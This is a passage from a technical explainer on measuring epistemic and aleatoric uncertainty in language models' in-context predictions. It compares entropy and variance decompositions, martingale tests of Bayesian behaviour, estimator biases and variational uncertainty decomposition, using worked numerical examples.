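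In the variance version, Θ is the configuration, and the labels are now the usual ones, with the variance of the conditional mean as the epistemic part. The two versions therefore differ in both their measure of spread and what they hold fixed, which is the configuration in this version and the set of examples in the other.

A small case shows the consequences. Suppose there are two sets of examples and two configurations, all equally likely, and the model always answers either 10 or 20:

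| What determines the answer | Entropy version: epistemic, aleatoric (nats) | Variance version: epistemic, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| The set of examples | 0, 0.69 | 0, 25 |
| The configuration | 0.69, 0 | 25, 0 |
| Chance, with equal probability each time | 0.69, 0 | 0, 25 |

The two versions agree when either the examples or the configuration determines the answer. But when the answer is random, all the uncertainty counts as epistemic in one version and aleatoric in the other. A researcher who computed both versions and found different "epistemic" rankings might conclude that entropy and variance disagree, when most of the difference came from holding different things fixed.

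It is also strange to call variation between sets of examples aleatoric. If the statistician in the number task repeatedly received new outputs for the same 15 inputs and fitted a line each time, the lines' values at x = −14 would have a standard deviation of about 3.9. This is the same as the posterior standard deviation when the noise level is known and the prior is flat. More examples in each set would shrink this spread, so it is epistemic in the usual sense.

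One of Ling and colleagues' own cases also supports this. They asked the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2 to name the emotion in a sentence, using the same examples. The "aleatoric" uncertainty was 0.372 for the smallest and 0.079 for the largest, although noise in the task itself should not depend on which model is answering.

Differences between configurations are not always epistemic. Suppose an outcome is 10 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, and a model predicts exactly those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, its answers average 14. At a temperature of 0, it always gives the most probable answer, 10. The variance of these two means is 4, and the formula counts it as epistemic uncertainty even though the model already predicts the correct distribution.

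Ling and colleagues tested how well each part identified wrong answers, using five datasets, three sizes of Llama 2 and two ways of choosing examples. Their "epistemic" score did better than their "aleatoric" score in 26 of the 30 combinations, measured by the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. Their "epistemic" score is expected entropy, which is usually called the aleatoric term, so under the usual naming the aleatoric term did better. Jayasekera and colleagues left the method out of their comparisons because it reverses the standard definitions.

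### Clarifications of an ambiguous question

A similar swap is better justified when what varies is the meaning of the question. Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach, called input clarification ensembling. Walha and colleagues, who build on it, give the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the researchers collect answers to each. The clarification takes the place of θ in the formula.

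Suppose both readings are equally likely, and the model is certain of a different answer to each. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, the expected entropy after clarification is zero, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The "parameter" here is what the user meant, which no amount of training data would reveal, so Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric. They call the expected entropy epistemic because any uncertainty that remains once the question is clear must come from the model's lack of knowledge.

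This reasoning depends on each clarified question having a single right answer. A question about tomorrow's coin toss is clear, but its expected entropy is 0.69 nats, which the method would classify as epistemic. It would also classify the noise in the number task as epistemic, although there is nothing to clarify. The approach suits factual questions, but it can't separate noise from ignorance in regression.

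Walha and colleagues keep these labels but measure spread differently. They convert each answer to a vector and compute an entropy from the similarities between the vectors, so two answers with nearly the same meaning add little uncertainty.

### A parameter implied by the predictions

The remaining substitute comes from the model's in-context predictions. If these satisfy a certain symmetry, they behave as if the model had a posterior over some θ, even though the model contains no θ.

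The symmetry is exchangeability. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if its joint probability doesn't depend on the order. De Finetti's theorem says that if this holds for sequences of every length, a parameter exists such that

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Given θ, the outcomes are independent, as in an ordinary statistical model. The distribution p(θ) acts as the prior, and conditioning on the examples in the prompt gives a posterior over θ.

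A prediction rule can have an implicit parameter. Suppose a rule predicts another one with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k ones among n binary outcomes. It assigns the sequence 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and it assigns 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 the same probability. A statistician who tosses a coin of unknown bias θ, and considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally plausible, would assign the same probabilities as the rule. The rule uses only counts, but its predictions imply the parameter θ.

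After 15 ones in 50 outcomes, the rule predicts a one with probability 0.308. The implied posterior over the bias has a variance of 0.0040, which is the epistemic variance. The aleatoric variance is 0.2090, and the mutual information is 0.0095 nats.

We can find the epistemic variance without writing down the posterior, because it appears in the relation between successive predictions, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Given θ, two future outcomes are independent, so any covariance between them must come from not knowing θ. For the counting rule, the probability that the next two outcomes are both one is 0.308 × 0.321 = 0.0987. If the outcomes were independent, it would be 0.308² = 0.0947. The difference, 0.0040, is the epistemic variance.

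The same holds for numerical answers. Suppose a perfectly Bayesian model answers the query x = −14, and we add its answer to the prompt and repeat the query. With the statistician's figures, the correlation between the two answers would be 15.2/19.2, or about 0.79. At x = 0.2 it would be only about 0.08, because the first answer would add little to what the examples already show about the line. We can detect this difference from a sequence of answers but not from a single predictive distribution.

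### Prompt order and the martingale test

A language model's predictions aren't necessarily exchangeable. They depend on the position of each token, so moving an example from the top of the prompt to the bottom can change the answer. When it does, de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply, and there may be no θ for the formulas to average over.

As a partial remedy, Jayasekera and colleagues present the examples in several random orders and average the predictions. In an experiment with binary labels, this brought the model closer to Bayesian behaviour.

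However, a predictor isn't necessarily exchangeable just because shuffling the past outcomes leaves its next prediction unchanged. For example, a rule might predict a one with probability 0.6 if most outcomes so far were ones, 0.4 if most were zeros and 0.5 if there is a tie. Its predictions depend only on the counts of ones and zeros, but it gives the sequence 1, 1, 0 a probability of 0.12 and the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.10, so it isn't exchangeable.

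The rule fails a condition called the martingale property, which says that a model's own guesses about missing data must not change its prediction on average:

$$p(y_{n+1} = y \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = p(y_{n+k} = y \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

After a single one, the majority rule predicts another one with probability 0.6. If the rule first generates an extra outcome, there is a 0.6 probability that it is a one, and the next prediction stays at 0.6. There is a 0.4 probability that it is a zero, which makes a tie and lowers the next prediction to 0.5. The average prediction is then 0.56, so it has changed without any new data. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations".

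They give the example of a drug company that is halfway through a 100-patient trial and asks a language model to fill in the remaining 50 results. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last, even though the order has no medical meaning.

Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, so violating it rules out exchangeability, but passing a test for it does not prove exchangeability. To test for the property, Falck and colleagues gave models a list of observations, typically had them generate 200 continuations, and compared the earlier parts of the continuations with the later parts. They also checked how successive values varied together. They used the same statistics from a standard Bayesian model to judge how much deviation chance could explain. To give the models a fair test, they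 removed outlying continuations and shuffled the observations.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin flips, 50 observed and 25 generated | Most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin flips, 50 observed and 100 generated | Models failed more often |
| Gaussian numbers, 100 observed and 50 generated | All models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diseases described in words, 80 observed and 40 generated | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

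The other models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3. Falck and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on the Gaussian task. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. For regression, the Gaussian result matters more than the partial success with coin flips. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

Long continuations fail more easily partly because errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

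Falck and colleagues also checked whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks as it should when the model observes more coin flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian model. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the older GPT-3.

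An approximately Bayesian model may be accurate enough for prediction but not for splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In the coin example with 50 observations, an error of 0.004 is trivial in the predicted probability, but in the covariance between successive predictions it could double the epistemic variance or reduce it to zero. The tolerable error in the covariance also shrinks with more examples, because the epistemic variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

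Jayasekera and colleagues accept these findings and try to work around them. Besides shuffling, they keep the generated sequences short, and their auxiliary-query method discards queries that shift the average prediction too much. They describe the result as approximately Bayesian, since a model can meet their conditions without being exchangeable.

### Martingale posteriors

If a model has the martingale property, we can turn its continuations into samples of θ. The idea is that someone who could see all future data would know θ, so uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about the data still missing. For the number task, the procedure would be:

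1. Give the language model the 15 pairs and have it generate several hundred more, one at a time, adding each new pair to the prompt.
2. Fit a straight line to the pairs, and record its slope, its height and the size of the noise.
3. Repeat the whole process many times, starting from the original 15 pairs.

Each fitted line is one candidate θ, and together the candidates are called a martingale posterior. Both formulas apply to the candidates as they would to the members of an ensemble. If the model is exchangeable and the fitted family of curves is right, the distribution of candidates approaches the true posterior as the continuations get longer. With the counting rule, for example, the final proportion of ones varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.063, the square root of the epistemic variance of 0.0040.

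Short continuations cause a different error. Falck and colleagues estimate θ from the generated data alone, so each estimate has sampling noise. By the law of total variance, this noise adds to the spread of the candidates. After 15 ones in 50 flips, a continuation of 25 flips adds 0.209/25, or about 0.0084, to an epistemic variance of 0.0040, so the estimate is about three times too large. With 100 flips it is about one and a half times too large. Longer continuations reduce this error, but they are also where language models fail the martingale test.

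The choice of what to fit in step 2 can matter even more. Jayasekera and colleagues call the fitted model a proxy, because nobody knows what form the language model's implicit θ has, or even how many dimensions. They tried four proxies on classification tasks and measured how far the resulting total uncertainty was from the entropy of the language model's own predictions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the distances were:

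| Proxy | Two classes along a line | Two interlocking half-moons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Quadratic | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| Cubic | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Kernel-based (a flexible curve) | 7.82 | 1.53 |

The kernel-based proxy was the worst on one task and the best on the other. On the first task, the cubic proxy came closer to the language model's predictions even though a linear model had generated the data. Jayasekera and colleagues found that the split was also highly sensitive to the choice of proxy.

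They didn't run this comparison on regression, but the choice of curve matters there too. Suppose a statistician with a flat prior allows for a quadratic curve in the number task instead of assuming a line. If the 15 inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the epistemic variance at x = −14 rises from about 15 to more than 400, but it hardly changes near the examples. Far from the data, an "epistemic" figure can therefore depend more on the assumed family of curves than on the examples.

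### A task vector inside the model

In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) look for the implicit parameter inside the network. Earlier research found that a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. Adding this representation to the network's internal state can make the model perform the task without examples.

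To find these heads, Chung and colleagues shuffle the labels of the examples, which usually makes the model's answers worse. They then replace the output of one head at a time with its average output on correctly labelled prompts, and keep the heads that do most to restore the right answer. For a new prompt, they add up these heads' outputs to get a "self-function vector", which stands in for θ. They inject the vector into the network as it answers, and call the entropy of the resulting prediction aleatoric. The epistemic part is the entropy of the original prediction minus this value.

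Chung and colleagues also propose a way to test such splits by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Flipping some of the examples' labels, or including questions with two correct answers, should raise the aleatoric part. Rewording the query and inserting odd characters should raise the epistemic part. In toy experiments, large models mostly showed this pattern, while in smaller models both parts changed together. They then built multiple-choice questions such as "Which of the following is a dog?", with one or two correct options out of four. They report that their method tracks the intended changes more reliably than existing methods.

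The method is for the entropy split, and in practice it uses one vector per prompt. The formula averages over many values of θ, and with only one, the difference may not be a mutual information. Suppose two values of θ are equally plausible, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the other a probability of 1. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.56 nats. If the injected vector represents the first value, the entropy after injection is 0.69 nats and the "epistemic" uncertainty is −0.13, but mutual information can't be negative. Chung and colleagues tried averaging over several vectors and found only marginal differences. But they built all the vectors from the same prompt's activations, so the vectors may vary less than a posterior over θ would.

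## How are the terms estimated when a language model answers in numbers?

Both formulas need the distribution of a number, but a language model produces text. Llama 2 writes 16.8 as four tokens, "1", "6", "." and "8", followed by a token that ends the number. Other models may use one token for several digits. Either way, the size of the number can depend on a late token. After "16", the model can write "." and then "8" to give 16.8, or write "8" immediately to give 168.

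### From tokens to a distribution

The simplest approach is to send the same prompt many times and keep the replies that are numbers. The sampling settings affect how much the answers vary. Piskorz and colleagues, for example, left out the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the probability. This trims the tails, so the answers vary less than the model's probabilities imply.

Anyone with access to the token probabilities can instead calculate the probability of a particular answer. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, did this with open models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. They multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens:

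$$p(\text{“16.8”}) = p(1)\; p(6 \mid 1)\; p(. \mid 16)\; p(8 \mid 16.)\; p(\text{end} \mid 16.8)$$

If the five factors are 0.6, 0.3, 0.95, 0.12 and 0.98, the product is about 0.020. Answers with one decimal place are 0.1 apart, so dividing by 0.1 turns this probability into a density of 0.20. The end token matters because without it, the probability of the string "12" would also include the probabilities of 120 and 1,200.

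The method doesn't guarantee that the probability of "12" equals the total probability the model gives to values between 12 and 13, since the model might also write 12.4. To check the method, Requeima and colleagues generated 1,000 answers per query and compared histograms of those answers with the calculated distributions. The two looked similar, but the researchers did not measure the difference. They also showed that Llama-3-70B could produce a distribution with two peaks.

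The order of the examples also affects the distribution. Requeima and colleagues got the most accurate predictions when they sorted the examples by distance from the query. Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples, so they lose any accuracy that sorting would add.

Another method needs less computation. It estimates the distribution from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. In work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Piskorz and colleagues trained small networks called probes to do this. They used Llama-2-7B to generate 100 possible next values for each of about 66,000 artificial time series. The input to each probe was the last token's hidden states from the model's last eight layers, a total of 32,768 numbers. One part of the probe predicted the answer's order of magnitude, and another predicted the value on that scale. Separate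 probes predicted the mean, the median and seven quantiles of the model's answers.

For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's estimate of the model's mean answer had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. The 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's answers, depending on the scale of the data. The probe's mean also predicted the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 generated answers.

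The probes did worse on unfamiliar data. On real time series, their 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the answers when the probes had trained on series from the same collections, 82.1% when they had trained on other real collections, and 67.7% when they had trained only on artificial series. Each probe also works for only one language model.

These probes give only the total spread. To split it, we could run a probe on several prompts that stand in for different values of θ and compare the predicted means. But a mean squared error of 0.006 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08, and if the errors differed from prompt to prompt, they would look like epistemic uncertainty.

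### Estimating the variance terms

Suppose we take K draws of whatever stands in for θ, such as K sets of examples, and collect n answers from each. An obvious estimate of the epistemic variance is the variance of the K average answers. But each average rests on only n answers, so it contains leftover noise with variance A/n, where A is the aleatoric variance. By the law of total variance, this adds to the true epistemic variance E:

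$$\text{expected variance of the averages} = E + \frac{A}{n}$$

Zhang and Chen (2026) prove in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* that this bias is exact for any number of draws. If A = 16, E = 1 and n = 4, the expected estimate is 5, five times the true value. For a given A, the bias depends only on the number of answers per draw, so more draws don't reduce it.

If we also compute the variance within each draw by dividing by n instead of n − 1, the aleatoric estimate is too low by the same A/n, and the two errors cancel in the total. The aleatoric estimate is then 12 and the epistemic estimate is 5. They add up to the correct total of 17, but the epistemic share is 29% instead of 6%.

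The bias can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. An input with E = 2 and A = 1 would get an epistemic estimate of 2.25, lower than the 5 for the input with E = 1 and A = 16. An experimenter who overlooked the bias would find that estimated epistemic variance rises with aleatoric variance, even if the true variances are unrelated.

The correction is to subtract the leftover noise. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, gives a general formula by Sun and colleagues, which simplifies when every draw has the same number of answers:

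$$\hat E = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^2$$

Here $\bar y_k$ is the average answer in draw k, $\bar y$ is the overall average, and $s_k^2$ is the variance within draw k, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. In the example, the second term is 16/4 = 4 on average, which leaves the correct value of 1. Zhang and Chen's printed version omits the division by n and would give −11.

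The corrected estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. In this example, with ten draws of four Gaussian answers each, its standard error is about 2.6, and it is negative about 38% of the time. Replacing negative values with zero would reintroduce some upward bias.

The best way to divide a fixed number of answers among draws depends on the ratio of noise to disagreement, A/E. For Gaussian answers, the best n (answers per draw) for the corrected estimate is close to this ratio, which is about 16 here. With 32 draws of 16 answers, 512 in total, the standard error is about 0.5. Without the correction, n has to grow with the total number of answers to keep the bias small. Zhang and Chen's formula then gives about 10 draws of 51 answers, and the typical error is about 0.7.

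Goda's own method needs only two answers per draw. The covariance of the two answers across draws is the epistemic variance, as it is for successive predictions, so there is no noise to subtract. The method works well when the draws disagree strongly, but in the noisy example it needs about four and a half times as many answers as the corrected estimate with n = 16.

The bias has a milder effect on the Gaussian formula for mutual information, ½ ln(1 + E/A). Replacing E with E + A/n adds 1/n to E/A at every input, so it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, apart from sampling error. It does raise the mutual information, in the example from 0.03 to 0.14 nats.

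### Estimating the entropy terms

Without token probabilities, we have to estimate the entropy from how often each answer occurs. This works badly with few answers. Suppose the model in the example writes its answers to two decimal places. The entropy of a single draw is then about 7.4 nats, but an estimate from four answers cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

The error is worse for mutual information. With ten draws of four answers each, the 40 answers will probably all be different. If they are, the estimated total entropy is ln 40 and the average entropy within a draw is ln 4, so the estimated mutual information is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This is the highest estimate possible with ten draws, while the true value is about 0.03 nats.

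Grouping the answers into wider bins reduces the error. With N answers in m bins, the entropy estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) when N is large. Even with eight bins and 100 answers per draw, the average entropy within the draws is too low by 0.035 nats and the total entropy by only 0.0035, so the estimated mutual information is too high by about 0.03, as large as the mutual information itself. Adding (m − 1)/(2N) back to each entropy removes most of this bias. But very wide bins can hide real disagreement, because two draws whose answers fall into the same bin look identical.

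A kernel density estimate avoids bins by placing a small bell curve on each answer and averaging the curves, but the result depends on their width. Guilhoto and colleagues note that models that only produce samples need such estimates for both entropy terms, and that the estimates may scale poorly with the number of outputs. The errors in the two terms also don't cancel when we subtract one from the other, because the total entropy is estimated from all Kn answers and each conditional entropy from only n.

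One shortcut estimates the entropy by evaluating the averaged curve only at the centres of the small bell curves. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, found that this substantially underestimates the entropy. For a single bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, so the estimate is too low, by exactly half a nat.

Token probabilities remove the need for bins or density estimates. Entropy is the average of −ln p(y), so we can estimate it by generating answers, calculating the probability of each and averaging the negative logarithms. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (Berry and Meger, 2023) describes this as the usual Monte Carlo estimate for ensembles. It is unbiased for any number of answers if we sample them from the same distribution we use to calculate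 their probabilities. Trimming the tails during sampling would make the estimate too low.

For mutual information, we also need the probability of each answer under the other draws, so that we can average

$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid \theta_k)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} p(y \mid \theta_j)}$$

over all the answers. With ten draws of four answers in the example, the standard error is about 0.04 nats. That is still larger than the true value of 0.03, but far smaller than the error of more than 2 nats from counting the same 40 answers.

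### Limits from the number of draws

As with ensembles, the mutual information from K equally weighted draws can't exceed ln K. With two draws, the limit is 0.69 nats, which is below the 0.78 nats the statistician would calculate at x = −14 in the number task. Even when the true value is below the limit, too few draws lead to an underestimate on average, because the expected entropy of a mixture of K predictions is lower than the entropy of the full predictive distribution. Too few answers per draw can cause an overestimate when we estimate entropy by counting, so a plausible figure may result from two errors that partly cancel.

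If each draw's prediction has a simple form, such as a Gaussian, we can bound the mutual information without generating any answers. Kolchinsky and Tracey's estimate needs only a measure of distance D between each pair of predictions:

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} e^{-D(p_i \,\|\, p_j)}\right)$$

If all the predictions are the same, every distance is zero and so is the estimate. If they are all far apart, only the terms with i = j remain and the estimate is ln K. The formula gives an upper bound when D is the KL divergence and a lower bound when D is the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln\int\sqrt{p_i(y)\,p_j(y)}\,dy$.

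For the four models that predicted a length in centimetres, the pairwise bounds are 0.25 and 0.73 nats, so the upper bound of 0.405 from moment matching is much tighter. But when the predictions form narrow, widely separated clusters, moment matching gives a loose bound, while the pairwise bounds meet at the exact value. Since both upper bounds are valid, we can calculate both and keep the lower one.

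Berry and Meger used the pairwise bounds to choose training data for ensembles that predict the motion of simulated robots. They report that the bounds were up to 100 times faster to calculate than Monte Carlo estimates. On a task with 257 outputs, the final prediction error was 3.4 with the KL version, 10.7 with Monte Carlo and 6.6 with randomly chosen data. On a simple curve with one output, the errors were about the same (1.47 and 1.54). A language model that predicts one number at a time is closer to the second case, so the bounds would mainly save time.

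### Rounding and stray answers

The numbers a language model writes are always rounded. Rounding to a fine grid with spacing Δ adds −ln Δ to both the total and the conditional entropy, so this term cancels in the mutual information. Rounding also has little effect on variance, adding about Δ²/12 to the aleatoric part.

Coarse rounding removes information from both measures. Suppose two draws predict means of 10.1 and 10.3, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The mutual information is 0.63 nats and the epistemic variance is 0.01. If the model rounds to whole numbers, nearly every answer is 10, and both figures fall to almost zero.

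Inconsistent rounding can make draws appear to disagree when they don't. For example, two draws may have the same broad distribution, but the model writes whole numbers in one and uses one decimal place in the other. Only about a tenth of the second draw's answers are whole numbers, so the mutual information between the written answer and the draw is about 0.53 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69, even though the two predictions have almost the same mean and variance. Rounding every answer to the coarser grid before calculating the entropy solves this problem.

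Stray answers have the opposite pattern, because they affect variance far more than entropy. If 1% of answers are 1,000 and the rest are near 10, the variance rises by about 0.01 × 0.99 × 990², or roughly 9,700. The entropy of the rounded answers rises by at most

$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats}$$

This is the entropy of a label that marks each answer as stray or normal, and mixing the two groups can't add more entropy than that.

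The correction for leftover noise determines whether a single stray answer counts as epistemic or aleatoric variance. If ten draws of ten answers contain 99 answers of 10 and one of 1,000, the average of the affected draw is 109 and the uncorrected epistemic variance is 980. The average variance within the draws is 9,801. The correction subtracts a tenth of that, also 980, which leaves an epistemic variance of zero. All the extra variance then counts as aleatoric, which makes sense for an error that occurred once in ten identical attempts. If all ten answers in one draw were 1,000, the extra variance would be entirely epistemic.

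Jayasekera and colleagues fit a Gaussian using a trimmed mean and the interquartile range, which reduce the influence of stray answers. However, trimming also removes rare but reasonable predictions.

### Access and cost

Variance can be computed from the text of the answers alone, so it works with any model that accepts a prompt. Ling and colleagues suggest that their entropy version may apply only to models whose token probabilities are available. Counting answers or fitting a curve can still give an entropy estimate from text alone, but with the biases described above.

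If a service returns the probabilities of only the tokens it generates, these are enough to estimate the entropy within each draw, but not the total entropy or the mutual information. Those two also require the probability of an answer from one draw under all the other prompts.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final digits depends on that particular reasoning. To get the probability of the answer given only the prompt, we would have to average over many lines of reasoning, so repeated sampling is usually more practical.

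| Method | Access needed | Cost for K draws with n answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected variance | Text | Kn generated answers |
| Entropy from counts | Text | Kn generated answers, often with n in the hundreds |
| Entropy from token probabilities | Probability of any given answer | Kn generated answers, plus K(K − 1)n probability calculations |
| Probe | Hidden states | K passes through the model, after training on millions of answers |

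With ten draws of four answers, the token-probability method needs 40 generated answers and another 360 probability calculations. Requeima and colleagues' timings suggest that each calculation is not much faster than generating an answer. With 10 examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B took 81 seconds to generate answers to 40 queries and one second to calculate the probabilities of the 40 true outputs. If they generated 50 answers per query, as they normally did, one answer took about 0.04 seconds to generate and one probability about 0.025 seconds to calculate. The 360 calculations would then take more than five times as long as generating the 40 answers, unless the software stored the processed prompts for reuse.

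Extra answers to the same prompt can add little time because the hardware generates them in parallel. Piskorz and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds for one answer from Llama-2-7B and 3.28 seconds for 100, compared with 0.034 seconds for a probe. At those speeds, if the prompts ran one after another, 160 answers would take about 18 seconds as ten prompts with 16 answers each, but about two minutes as 80 prompts with two answers each.

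## Can the split be computed without sampling parameters?

At NeurIPS 2025, Jayasekera and colleagues presented variational uncertainty decomposition, a way around the missing parameter. ("Variational" methods replace a quantity that is too hard to compute with a bound, then make the bound as tight as possible.) The method asks the model an extra question (an auxiliary query) and adds one of the model's own answers to the prompt as if it were a real example. It then measures how much less uncertain the prediction for the original query becomes. An extra example reduces ignorance but not noise, so this drop shows how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

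The sampled answer is a hypothetical outcome, used to see how the next prediction would change, and contains no new information about the world. In the two earlier cases at x = −14, the predictive distribution was half on 13 and half on 21. The auxiliary query can repeat x = −14 in both cases. If one candidate always predicts 13 and the other always predicts 21, a sampled answer of 13 rules out the second candidate, and the new prediction is 13 with certainty. The entropy falls from 0.69 nats to zero and the variance from 16 to zero, so all the uncertainty was epistemic. If a single candidate produces both numbers at random, an answer of 13 doesn't change the prediction, so all the uncertainty was aleatoric.

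### Why the method gives a bound

Let z be the auxiliary query and u its sampled answer. The aleatoric estimate is the average uncertainty left after adding z and u to the prompt, which is $\mathbb{E}_u[H(y \mid u)]$ for entropy and $\mathbb{E}_u[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid u)]$ for variance. Jayasekera and colleagues prove that neither estimate can be smaller than the true aleatoric term for any z.

The reason is that one answer can't reveal more about the next outcome than θ itself does. Someone who knew θ would learn nothing further from u, because the answer and the outcome are independent given θ. For entropy, this means that the mutual information splits into two parts:

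$$I(y;\theta) = \underbrace{I(y;u)}_{\text{recovered}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[I(y;\theta \mid u)]}_{\text{gap}}$$

The recovered part is the total entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The gap between the full epistemic part and the recovered part is the information that θ would still provide about the outcome with u already in the prompt, and it can't be negative.

For variance, we apply the law of total variance to the prediction after each answer and average over the answers:

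$$\mathbb{E}_u[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid u)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid u}(m(\theta))\big]}_{\text{gap}}$$

Each answer changes the posterior, but the changes average to zero, so the first term on the right is the ordinary aleatoric variance. The gap is the average epistemic variance that would remain after one more answer.

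Subtracting either estimate from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. Since every query gives a valid bound, we can try several and keep the query with the lowest aleatoric estimate. The proofs assume that the query without its answer reveals nothing about θ.

### Repeating the query once

A Gaussian example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the epistemic variance is v, and the auxiliary query repeats the original input. One answer reduces the epistemic variance to v/(1 + v). The two versions therefore recover

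$$\text{variance: } \frac{v^2}{1+v} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy: } \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1+v)^2}{1+2v}$$

| v | Epistemic variance recovered | Share | Mutual information recovered (nats) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 of 0.1 | 9% | 0.004 of 0.048 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 of 1 | 50% | 0.144 of 0.347 | 42% |
| 10 | 9.1 of 10 | 91% | 0.88 of 1.20 | 73% |

Jayasekera and colleagues derive the entropy result for Gaussian processes. They conclude that the estimate is good near the examples, where the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. The absolute gap is smaller there. For variance, it is 0.09 at v = 0.1 and 0.5 at v = 1. But the estimate also recovers a smaller share of the epistemic part, and at v = 0.1 the entropy and variance versions both miss more than nine tenths of it.

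As a result, the method exaggerates the contrast between inputs. In the number task, the statistician's epistemic variance is 42 times as high at x = −14 as at x = 0.2. The method recovers about 12 and 0.03 at these inputs, a ratio of about 400. For mutual information, the true ratio is 18 and the recovered ratio is about 144. The method counts the epistemic variance it misses as aleatoric, so its aleatoric estimate rises from about 4.3 at x = 0.2 to 7.2 at x = −14, although the noise variance is 4 at both.

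The bound can also change how the variance formula ranks inputs, because the variance version recovers only E²/(A + E), the expected reduction in variance from one observation. Take the earlier inputs P, with E = 1 and A = 1, and Q, with E = 4 and its noise variance raised to 100. Q has the larger epistemic variance, but the method recovers only 0.15 for Q and 0.5 for P. Mutual information also ranks P higher, so the bound makes the variance and entropy formulas agree on these inputs, although their exact epistemic terms rank them in opposite orders.

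In the Gaussian case, the entropy version preserves its ranking because the true and recovered values are both increasing functions of E/A alone. Comparing the two formulas with this method could therefore understate how much they disagree.

### Better queries and more answers

More answers narrow the gap. After n answers to the repeated query, the remaining epistemic variance is v/(1 + nv), so recovering 90% of the epistemic variance at v = 0.1 takes 90 answers. Jayasekera and colleagues derive the same relation for the button game with Gaussian payouts and find that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the player started with almost no idea of a button's payout and has pressed it ten times, one imagined press recovers about a tenth of the epistemic variance and ten recover half.

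In practice they add only one pair at a time, which keeps the search for a good query manageable and the generated sequences short.

Querying a different input can sometimes recover more of the epistemic variance than repeating the same one. For linear regression, Jayasekera and colleagues show that enough extreme queries close the gap completely, provided that every component of the input can be made arbitrarily large. A straight line with an unknown height doesn't quite meet this condition, because no single input reveals the height without noise. Still, the statistician could learn the slope almost exactly from an answer at a very distant input. The epistemic variance at x = −14 would fall from 15.2 to about 0.27, so one such query would recover 98% of it, compared with 79% for repeating x = −14. But this works only if the model assigns no probability to rules other than a line.

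Jayasekera and colleagues compared four ways to choose the query:

- repeating the original input
- shifting it slightly
- drawing a random input from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the example inputs
- Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next

On a yes-or-no task, repeating the input gave the lowest aleatoric estimates for both Qwen models tested, but it tended to distort the average prediction more than the other methods did. For inputs that vary continuously, small shifts worked best overall.

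### The algorithm for numerical answers

For regression, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the examples in random order, ask for the output at x*, and record one sampled number. Repeat with new orders, then fit a Gaussian to the numbers. Its entropy or variance is the total uncertainty.
2. Choose several auxiliary queries near x*. In the regression experiments there were five, each equal to x* plus Gaussian noise. The noise had a tenth of the standard deviation of the example inputs, which is about 0.2 in the number task.
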